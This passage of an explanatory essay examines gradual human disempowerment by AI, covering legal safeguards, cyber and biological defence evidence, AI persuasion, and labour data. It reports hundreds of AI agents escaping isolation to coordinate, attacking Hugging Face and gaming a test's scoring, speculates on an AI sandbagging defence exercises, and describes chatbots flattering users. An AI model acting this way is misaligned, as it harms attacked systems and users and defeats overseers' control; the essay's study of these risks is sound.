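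Salib and Goldstein mainly want to prevent catastrophic violence, so their proposal could still count as a success if AI systems peacefully came to own nearly everything. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* goes further and argues for a future in which humans share power with AIs instead of keeping control. Anyone who wants humanity to decide its own future has more reason to hesitate before accepting either position.

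Whether to let AI own property depends on whether people can stop misaligned AI from acting independently. If they can, giving it property reduces their influence and adds little safety. If they can't, a ban on AI ownership may only lead AI systems to hold property secretly through people they pay. Some US states have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024.

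### Keeping government in human hands

Since property depends on the law, people also need to keep control of those who make and enforce it. A legislature could require every minister, judge and police chief to be human, or reserve particular decisions for people, such as whether to imprison someone or go to war. The European Union has a partial rule of this kind. Since 2018, its data protection law has given people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. Its AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. In September 2025, by contrast, Albania's prime minister named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement, promising that this would end corruption in government contracts.

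Backlogs and limited budgets make it hard to maintain rules that reserve decisions for humans. A judge who has to approve 200 AI-written rulings in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. The court would satisfy the law, but in practice the AI would be deciding the cases. A useful rule would therefore have to limit how many cases a judge could take, and parliament would have to pay for more judges. Kulveit and colleagues would also require AI systems or their output to be understandable enough for people to navigate the law and public institutions themselves.

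Better voting methods could give people more influence over the decisions they still make. Under quadratic voting, each person gets a budget of credits, and casting n votes on an issue uses n² credits. With 100 credits, a voter can cast ten votes on one issue or five votes on each of four, so a minority with strong preferences can outvote a nearly indifferent majority. Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used the method in 2019 to rank spending bills.

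Other governments have consulted citizens chosen by lot. An Irish citizens' assembly recommended changing the country's abortion law before voters approved the change in 2018, and Belgium's German-speaking community has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. These assemblies have some protection against AI because organisers know who the members are, whereas a program could flood an open consultation with comments. But politicians usually decide whether to set up an assembly and whether to follow its advice, and many do not want to share control of the agenda.

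Governments could also limit AI's influence on politics by stopping AI systems from voting, donating or lobbying, or by requiring campaigns to disclose when they use AI to persuade people. South Korea bans deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations) from election campaigning in the 90 days before a vote. In 2024, American regulators ruled that automated calls with AI-generated voices need the recipient's consent. Broader limits would face legal challenges over free speech and opposition from the AI industry. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. Rules against deepfakes also don't limit AI's influence on a minister who openly asks an AI for advice and always follows it.

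*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measuring the problem as well as trying to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national output separately from labour and capital, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much it spends without supervision. In politics, they would monitor the complexity of new laws and the role of AI in courts and security services. Statistical agencies would have to collect the economic data from companies that might prefer not to disclose it. The US Census Bureau already asks businesses whether they use AI, but a yes could mean anything from checking spelling to deciding whom to dismiss.

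Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. Countries that accept the cost may also fall behind those that do not, and the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least power.

A country could make such rules harder to undo by putting them in its constitution while its people still have bargaining power. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that affects its basic principles of democracy and human dignity. A similar clause could reserve the vote and the highest offices for humans. Its force would depend on the judges who interpreted it and the police who enforced their rulings, so those are among the first jobs a country would need to keep for humans.

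## Evidence on whether defenders can keep up with AI attackers

The legal remedies also depend on defence against attack, because constitutions and courts protect people only as long as nobody can overthrow them. Buterin expects well-equipped defenders to hold out against a somewhat stronger AI, but Kokotajlo expects them to lose if the leading AIs are misaligned. Nobody can test either prediction with a superintelligence, but researchers have measured how well current AI attacks and defends computer networks, and how much it helps people handle viruses or change one another's beliefs.

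Many of these measurements cover only the attacker's performance. An AI that breaks into 60% of undefended networks might break into half of the defended ones, or none. Evidence on whether defenders can keep up has to come from tests that include a defender, or from records of how quickly people repair the weaknesses that AI finds.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a newer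 version finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol finished The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts.

These ranges had no active defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, and that its performance against well-defended ones is unknown.

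*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) fills part of that gap by adding AI defenders to several sets of simulated networks, with up to 30 machines each. AI attackers succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time when nobody defended, and between 0% and 55% when AI agents did. Defenders did best where they could monitor the network well. Models that an organisation can run on its own computers also defended competently against leading models, which is close to what Buterin predicts.

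The result is encouraging, but the strongest attacker in that study was Claude Opus 4.6, which completed an average of 16 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. Even a low success rate can be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. An attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

Repeated attempts also give defenders more chances to notice an attack. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that leading models could exploit real weaknesses in websites and move through company-style networks. But their results varied widely between runs, they struggled with long sequences of actions after breaking in, and they left warning signs when defences were active. These signs are useful only if somebody responds to them. SecurityBrief reported that in a benchmark by the security company Simbian, current models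 fell well short of working as defenders on their own, though Simbian sells security products and so has an interest in that finding.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can repair a flaw before anyone attacks, an advantage these exercises leave out. Two programmes try to increase this advantage by giving defenders early or privileged access to strong AI. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners and added about 150 organisations in 15 countries in June, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidising access to its programme, Daybreak.

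AI has made software flaws much easier to find. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the project's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with an older model. In October, Anthropic raised its count to at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that this figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, so outsiders cannot check it.

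Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. According to Anthropic's running count (2026), its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in this software by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, some without outside review. The maintainers had patched 629 of these, or about 12%.

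Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, disputes even that number. Anthropic also keeps a detailed ledger of individual flaws, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 marked as fixed there. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the two records already disagreed in September.

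| | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Patched, according to Anthropic's summary | 421 | 629 |
| Patched, according to Anthropic's ledger | 202 | 217 |

On Anthropic's more favourable figures, maintainers patched 208 flaws in about eight weeks. At that rate, clearing the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take more than three years, even if Anthropic reported no more. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are duplicates or describe harmless bugs. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, rated six as low severity, and had yet to decide on the other nine.

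In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported by then had a patch, so an average based on finished repairs would leave out the slowest cases. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

Companies that repair their own code have done better. Anthropic's customers used one of its tools to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI reports that human reviewers have marked over 70,000 findings from its Codex Security tool as fixed. Microsoft released about 100 security fixes a month in 2025, but more than 1,400 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Paid staff who know the code can use AI to repair it quickly, but a volunteer with a full-time job may not have time to fix the additional flaws AI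 finds.

AI could also write more of the patches. Canonical, which develops the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish checking them. This saves time but may add new flaws. The Hacker News cites research in which AI introduced a security weakness in about 44% of coding tasks.

### The race after a patch

A patch protects only the computers that install it. It also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Google and the security firm Mandiant found at least one operation in which AI turned newly released patches into working attacks without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). If an attacker needs one day to do this and a hospital needs 21 days to test and install the patch, the hospital is exposed for 20 days, and finding the flaw sooner would not shorten that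 period.

Attackers sometimes find a flaw before defenders do. A group that Google suspects of links to China exploited a flaw in VMware's vCenter, which companies use to manage their servers, for more than two months before a fix was available. Developers also cannot count on a flaw staying secret while they work on it. Several times, someone has independently discovered a flaw that AI had already found in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. The OpenSSH team now plans to release fixes more often as a result.

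So far, attackers have used a small proportion of known flaws. Hackaday puts the number catalogued in 2026 at roughly 95,000, of which about 200 are on the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited. VulnCheck attributes 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and has found attacks on two. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The figures are also consistent with defenders having repaired the most useful flaws in time, or with attackers not yet having AI good enough to exploit the rest.

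Defender-access programmes are also more centralised than Buterin would like, because the AI company decides who counts as a defender. In a test reported by The Hacker News, Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 hacking tasks for ordinary users of Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for users approved only for defensive work. They blocked none for users approved to test security by simulating attacks, and the model completed 34 of the tasks for that group. The restrictions make misuse harder, but an organisation that fails the vetting, or never applies, has to defend itself with less help from the model.

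Decentralised defence may not need the strongest model for much of its work. When AISI used several leading models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, every model found something worth fixing. AISI estimates that open-weight models, which can be used without a company's approval, trail the leading models by four to seven months in cyber skills. Whether that gap is small enough depends on the timing inequality described earlier. In cybersecurity, the slowest step for defenders is now often fixing the weaknesses.

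### Seven hundred agents at once

The ranges mostly test a single attack, but a powerful AI could launch many together. This happened on a small scale in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR found that these agents belonged to a group of about 1,200 that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The group had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The attackers' main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

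The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. Although OpenAI had the best view of what its agents were doing, it made this discovery a week after the attack had ended.

People could not have supervised the agents by reading everything they wrote. At ten seconds each, the 70,000 messages and files would take one person about 194 hours to read, or nearly five working weeks. AI monitors could read faster, but a monitor with the same flaws as the agents might miss the same things.

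A large group should be easier to detect in one respect. If each of 700 agents independently had a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm would be 99.9%. But agents that communicate can warn one another about what sets off alarms, so their chances are not independent. And after an alarm about one agent, defenders will not know that hundreds of others are involved unless they can connect the evidence quickly. The agents were meant to be isolated so that they could not cooperate, which suggests that defenders need to check for unexpected communication and be able to stop a whole group at once.

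The incident is limited evidence about a takeover, because the agents were pursuing a test score and OpenAI could still shut them down. An AI that had copied itself onto computers outside its developer's control would be much harder to contain.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, researchers have tested attack skills more carefully than defences. AISI reports that current models far surpass people with doctorates on its biology questions, but that knowledge alone is not enough to match the laboratory support an experienced researcher can give.

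*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with practical laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Both groups attempted tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

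The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% without AI. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate, barely changed it or raised it substantially. The trial is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but it is much less informative about trained scientists or the stronger models released since, and it did not include anyone trying to stop an outbreak.

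### Clean air, early warning and fast vaccines

The main question for defence is how much protection people have installed. Buterin assumed that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of four. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has recommended since 2023 that occupied buildings aim for at least five changes of clean air an hour, but this is not a legal requirement. Before that, in 2020, the US Government Accountability Office estimated that 41% of school districts needed to replace or update heating and ventilation systems in at least half of their schools.

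Filters that clean air well in a laboratory may prevent fewer infections in daily life. In a randomised trial in three Australian care homes, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024, researchers put high-grade filters in residents' rooms. They found no clear reduction in respiratory infections among all 135 participants, although the residents who completed the trial had fewer infections with the filters than without. People also breathe one another's air in dining rooms and lounges, so filtering a whole building might work better. The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, but it does not support a fourfold cut.

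Detection of outbreaks has improved, but unevenly. American officials confirmed bird flu in dairy cattle in March 2024. Genetic analysis later suggested that the virus had been spreading in the herds since around the end of 2023, in animals that farmers saw every day. Sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater could reveal a virus that nobody was looking for, and the research group SecureBio already does this at selected American sites. A warning system with gaps might still catch a natural outbreak, but an attacker could start one somewhere it did not cover.

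Britain authorised the first fully tested Covid vaccine 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to reduce this to 100 days, and Buterin wants protection within a month. If doctors identified a virus when 100 people had it, and cases doubled every week with nothing else slowing the outbreak, there would be about 2,000 cases after 30 days and 2 million after 100.

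The technology for a much better biological defence exists, but deployment is far behind, and governments have not consistently treated it as urgent. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, even though manufacturers can redesign mRNA vaccines faster than any other kind. This supports Yudkowsky's doubt that societies will build defences in time.

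### Persuasion and correction

AI now persuades people better than skilled humans do in some tests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI, Oxford and elsewhere found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), a study by many of the same researchers, tested 19 models on about 77,000 people. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

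AI's ability to persuade can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans each talked with an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a follow-up by Costello and colleagues, compared attack and defence more directly. It found that an AI could strengthen people's belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it could weaken it. A second conversation, in which AI corrected the false claims, reversed the increase in belief. Instructing the AI to use only accurate information also made it less able to promote conspiracy theories.

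Truth therefore seems to have a modest advantage when a corrective conversation happens. But the participants had agreed to take part, whereas someone who has come to trust a manipulative chatbot might never start a conversation with a second one.

Community Notes reaches people who have not asked for a correction, but the notes often appear late, partly because they have to wait for agreement across political divides. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) estimates that posts received 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared. Over a post's whole life the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the sharing had already happened. More than 90% of the notes that users write never appear publicly, according to a 2025 analysis by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas.

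None of these studies tests the defence Buterin relies on most, a personal AI that warns its user during a conversation with a stronger persuader. Correcting a belief afterwards is a different task, and it may be too late if the person has already sent money, voted or handed over a password.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about how far behind defenders can be and still stop attacks, so the most useful exercises would vary that gap. Researchers could give attackers the newest model and defenders models that were three, six or twelve months older, then run many attacks on the same networks. Buterin's position would look stronger if the attackers' success rate hardly rose as the gap widened, while a steep rise at a three-month gap would be good evidence for Kokotajlo's view that a small lead is decisive.

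A test would need to vary computing power separately from the strength of the model. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that attackers kept improving as they used more computing power, with no sign of a limit. Defenders might make up for a weaker model by running more copies of it, but nobody knows how many copies they would need if they were six months behind.

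The exercises should also include people, because real defenders need managers to approve repairs and staff to respond to alarms. AISI commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomised trial in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges to test how much AI helped less skilled attackers. A similar trial could randomly assign AI to the defenders as well. It should measure how long the organisation takes to notice, contain and recover from an attack. It should also measure whether the organisation keeps working, because a hospital that stops an attack by switching off all its computers also disrupts its own services.

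Biological defences need trials in ordinary buildings. Researchers could install filters in randomly chosen schools and count infections over several winters, or release harmless tracer particles without warning to see how quickly monitors detected them. To test defences against persuasion, they could give half the participants a personal AI weaker than the AI trying to persuade them, then compare what the two groups believed and did a month later.

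A misaligned AI might deliberately lose such an exercise so that people would neglect their defences. This would be more likely to be noticed if the attackers included models from several companies, human hackers, and models trained specifically to attack. Repeating the exercises with each new generation of models would show whether the delay defenders can tolerate is growing or shrinking, which matters more for the dispute than the result against any one model.

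## Evidence on whether people are losing influence

Evidence on whether people are gradually losing influence has to come from ordinary life, such as what people ask AI to do, who makes decisions and whom companies hire. A staged exercise can't test for it because there is no attack to repel. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence as AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for them. Many informed people doubt this, and most of their reasons would hold even if AI kept improving.

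### Why people might stay in charge

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors and trained people to work in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society only as fast as organisations change, which is much more slowly than models improve.

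In a World Bank talk with the same title, Narayanan pointed to a big gap between models and products. A language model has to become something like a code editor before programmers can use it, and people then have to change how they work. Even a finished product may work poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it.

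AI adoption is slow compared with the pace of AI research, but not compared with the spread of electricity. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of all firms would use it within five years. Electric motors took about four decades from the first power stations to provide half the power in American factories.

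Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control of the AI they adopt. They think a growing part of many jobs will consist of setting AI's tasks, monitoring it and limiting what it can access, and that this needs no drastic new policy. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, they consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

They predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues have since cast some doubt on this by finding AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations, although giving to charity is hardly acting against one's interests. The experiments on human–AI teams are a more serious problem for their view, because the results suggest that employers will have little commercial reason to pay for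 supervision once AI does better alone.

Many economists expect the tasks that AI cannot do to limit how much it can raise output. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out this idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Suppose a product takes twenty steps of equal length and AI makes nineteen of them instant. Output per worker can then rise twentyfold at most. The people who do the last step would also have a lot of bargaining power, because nothing could be finished without them.

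Radiology is the usual example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), Deena Mousa reports that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, and radiologists earned an average of $520,000. Reading scans takes only about a third of their time, and they spend much of the rest talking to patients and other doctors.

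This is good evidence that a machine can match people at a job's best-known task without replacing them. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because workers have leverage over production only until someone automates the last step. Even before then, if nineteen of twenty steps are automated, a factory that employed twenty people may need only one of them for the remaining step.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises a different objection, that people will fight back. He complains that in accounts of gradual disempowerment every reaction makes the problem worse. This is a little harsh on Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether governments or public opinion might restrain the economy. But they treat resistance mainly as an objection to answer, while he thinks it is what will most likely happen.

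Jedlička argues that people respond to what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. Customers who wrongly think their bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may strike, riot or vote for bans long before AI could do so. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", and thinks some of the most serious disruption could come from it as well as from AI itself.

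In 2023, when AI could still barely write a usable script, Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use it. They won partly because the studios still needed them, so the strike supports both Jedlička's view that people resist and Duvenaud's view that people's usefulness gives them power.

Resistance in one place can also fail to stop competition from elsewhere. Public opposition has kept genetically modified crops out of most of the European Union's fields, but farmers there feed their animals imported soya, much of it genetically modified. A country that protected its human designers or programmers might likewise import work done by AI abroad.

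The economist Robin Hanson accepts that machines may succeed people and asks why that would be so bad. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he suggests thinking of AI systems as humanity's descendants, since people make them and train them on human culture. He also argues that every generation is followed by later ones whose values would have shocked it.

Duvenaud told Wiblin that people should keep control so that they can make this choice themselves. He said they could still create a world of other beings if they came to think it would be wonderful, and that he would find it strange if the best possible future required everyone alive to have a terrible time. Wiblin objected that some things might be good even if no human approved of them, and that conscious AIs might have preferences that also deserved weight. Employment figures and surveys cannot resolve this disagreement, because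 someone who shares Hanson's values could see a steady loss of human influence as a successful handover.

### What people hand over to chatbots

Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to know what AI will do to society. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they admit that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots took most observers by surprise. They add that AI had not manipulated elections in the way many people had predicted.

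*Who's in Charge?* examined this kind of harm in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Anthropic researchers led the study, with Duvenaud and another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Having AI models rate the conversations protected users' privacy.

The study treats a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. For example, if a woman wants to save a local forest, a chatbot could persuade her that the land is only scrub or pressure her to care more about jobs than trees. If she asked it to write to the council for her, it could send something she doesn't believe. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered.

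A transcript seldom reveals what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm.

| What the ratings found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as a personal crisis | About 1 in 300 |
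| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software | Under 1% |

These proportions are small, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the kind in the first row. The AI more often endorsed what people already believed than invented something false. It told some users they were right that criminal gangs or government agents were watching them. It also wrote complete messages for people to send to partners and relatives, and a few of those users came back to say "it wasn't me".

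Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual when the potential for harm was moderate or severe. Ratings fell below normal when people had acted on the AI's advice in ways they regretted, but not when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false. A company that trains its AI to please customers will therefore get little warning of these harms from their ratings. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses to judge which answers people prefer, and found that its scores neither encouraged nor discouraged harmful answers overall.

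The problem also seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025 in a set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. It grew within the riskiest subjects too, so a shift towards more personal topics does not fully explain the increase. But different people may have been leaving ratings by the end of the period, or users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

The study is much better evidence about individuals than about humanity's share of power. It covers one company's chatbot, looks at each conversation separately, and cannot compare users with similar people who asked a friend, even though friends flatter too. It is most relevant to the cultural part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because it shows people rewarding an AI for taking over their judgement. The effects on individuals could also add up. If thousands of residents ask the same assistant to write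 to the council about the forest, the council may hear the assistant's opinion thousands of times.

### Who can still decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, by Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of the American research organisation RAND, analyses collective decisions in terms of "decisive coalitions", which are groups that can settle a question if their members agree. It describes three ways AI can weaken people's control. AI can replace people who used to take part in decisions, become one of the deciders, or choose the options that people see.

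A committee of five that decides by majority shows how these differ. Any three members can carry a vote, and there are ten such groups of three.

| Who votes | Votes needed | Smallest winning groups | Of these, all human | Of these, all AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Three people, after the committee loses two seats | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Three people and two AIs | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
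| Two people and three AIs | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Five people, with an AI choosing the options | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With two AIs on the committee, the three people still have a majority, but they need an AI's vote unless they all agree. The last row looks exactly like the first, which is why control over the options is hard to detect.

An AI that sets the agenda may be able to decide the outcome even without removing any options, by choosing the order of the votes. Suppose a council has three equal parties and one plot of land. The first party prefers a clinic, then a library, then a park. The second prefers the library, then the park, then the clinic. The third prefers the park, then the clinic, then the library. If the council votes on the library against the park and then puts the winner against the clinic, the clinic wins. If it starts with the clinic against the library, the park wins,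 and if it starts with the clinic against the park, the library wins.

Moon and Boudreaux's model ends with a single smallest group able to decide everything. That group could be made up of generals or AIs, so anyone using the model to track human disempowerment needs to record the group's members as well as its size.

The model describes how people could lose control but doesn't provide evidence that they are losing it. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux warns that this loss may happen without a clear, dramatic moment. He suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks each system controls.

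Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose an AI at a benefits office wrongly rejects 10 claims in every 100, and officials reverse 9 of them. If a better AI wrongly rejects only 2 in every 100, equally careful officials would reverse about 2, while officials who had stopped reading the files would reverse none. The override rate would fall sharply in either case, so the fall alone wouldn't show whether officials were still checking the AI's decisions.

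*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing people by sending them cases they ought to flag. If a manager added 50 wrong rejections to the cases under review, careful officials would catch about 45, and officials who approved every case would catch none. A commenter pointed out that people may spot a mistake and keep quiet, for example because they fear liability. The test should therefore follow each case until somebody corrects it.

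Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to check whether they could return decisions to people. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill lose it and then have to rely on AI to fix AI's failures. There is some evidence of skill loss in medicine. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked at colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign AI at random, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall.

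Mitchell's remedy is "strategic friction", planned points at which a person has to stop and think. For instance, a clinic could have doctors do one examination in five without AI, although some patients would miss its benefit.

### Young workers

If AI were already making people less useful, employment should fall first in jobs that AI does well. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford track this with American payroll records. In August 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, put employment in this group 19% below that of its peers.

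Most workers have not lost their jobs to AI, as the update's title indicates. The first version found that employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown, which fits the idea that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than experience. The gap between younger and older workers could therefore do lasting harm, as in the earlier example of the law firm that stopped training juniors.

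Other studies have found little or no effect on workers. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers since late 2022, but it did find some signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into the most exposed jobs.

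These findings can be reconciled. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a café, so she is counted neither as a dismissed programmer nor as unemployed. Denmark may also differ from America, and the Danish data ended before AI agents became common. But something other than AI may explain the loss of junior jobs, because interest rates rose and technology companies stopped expanding at about the same time as chatbots arrived. The Stanford researchers tried to allow for this by comparing workers within the same firm, but a firm short of money may cut junior jobs first regardless of AI.

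A shortage of entry-level jobs hurts young people, but it does not show that workers as a group have less power. The labour share is closer to measuring the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% for businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Most of the decline happened between about 2000 and the early 2010s, long before ChatGPT, and economists still disagree about the causes. Attributing a further fall to AI will require separating it from that older trend.

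### Oil states and AI states

The comparison of AI-run states with rentier states relies on the assumption that oil income makes governments less democratic. Political scientists have tested that assumption for decades.

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income, religion and other differences. He thought oil money let governments keep taxes low and pay for favours, so people made fewer demands. He also thought it paid for police and soldiers, and made countries rich without the education and specialised work that usually help people organise.

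Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Saudi Arabia had a king before it had an oil industry, so comparing it with Denmark does not show how oil affected its government. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, and tested whether each became less democratic as it came to rely on oil or minerals. In general the countries did not, and in some tests greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

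Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed those data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They found that oil did make it harder for countries to become democratic, but only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. Many governments then took over their oil industries and received the money themselves.

If they are right, the main question is whether the income reaches the government. Most AI profits now go to companies, and most countries have no leading AI company to tax. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. It compares AI to oil and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. But the tax would also give governments income that does not come from workers, which is what worries people about oil. Passing it early would help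 only if the law also gave citizens a say in how the money is used, and made that say hard for later governments to take away.

The same paper claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is inaccurate for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income countries. The Gulf is a better example of relative disempowerment. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, while many citizens live comfortably on government salaries and have little say over who rules them. Kuwait's citizens had more say because they elected a parliament with real powers, but in May 2024 the emir suspended it for up to four years.

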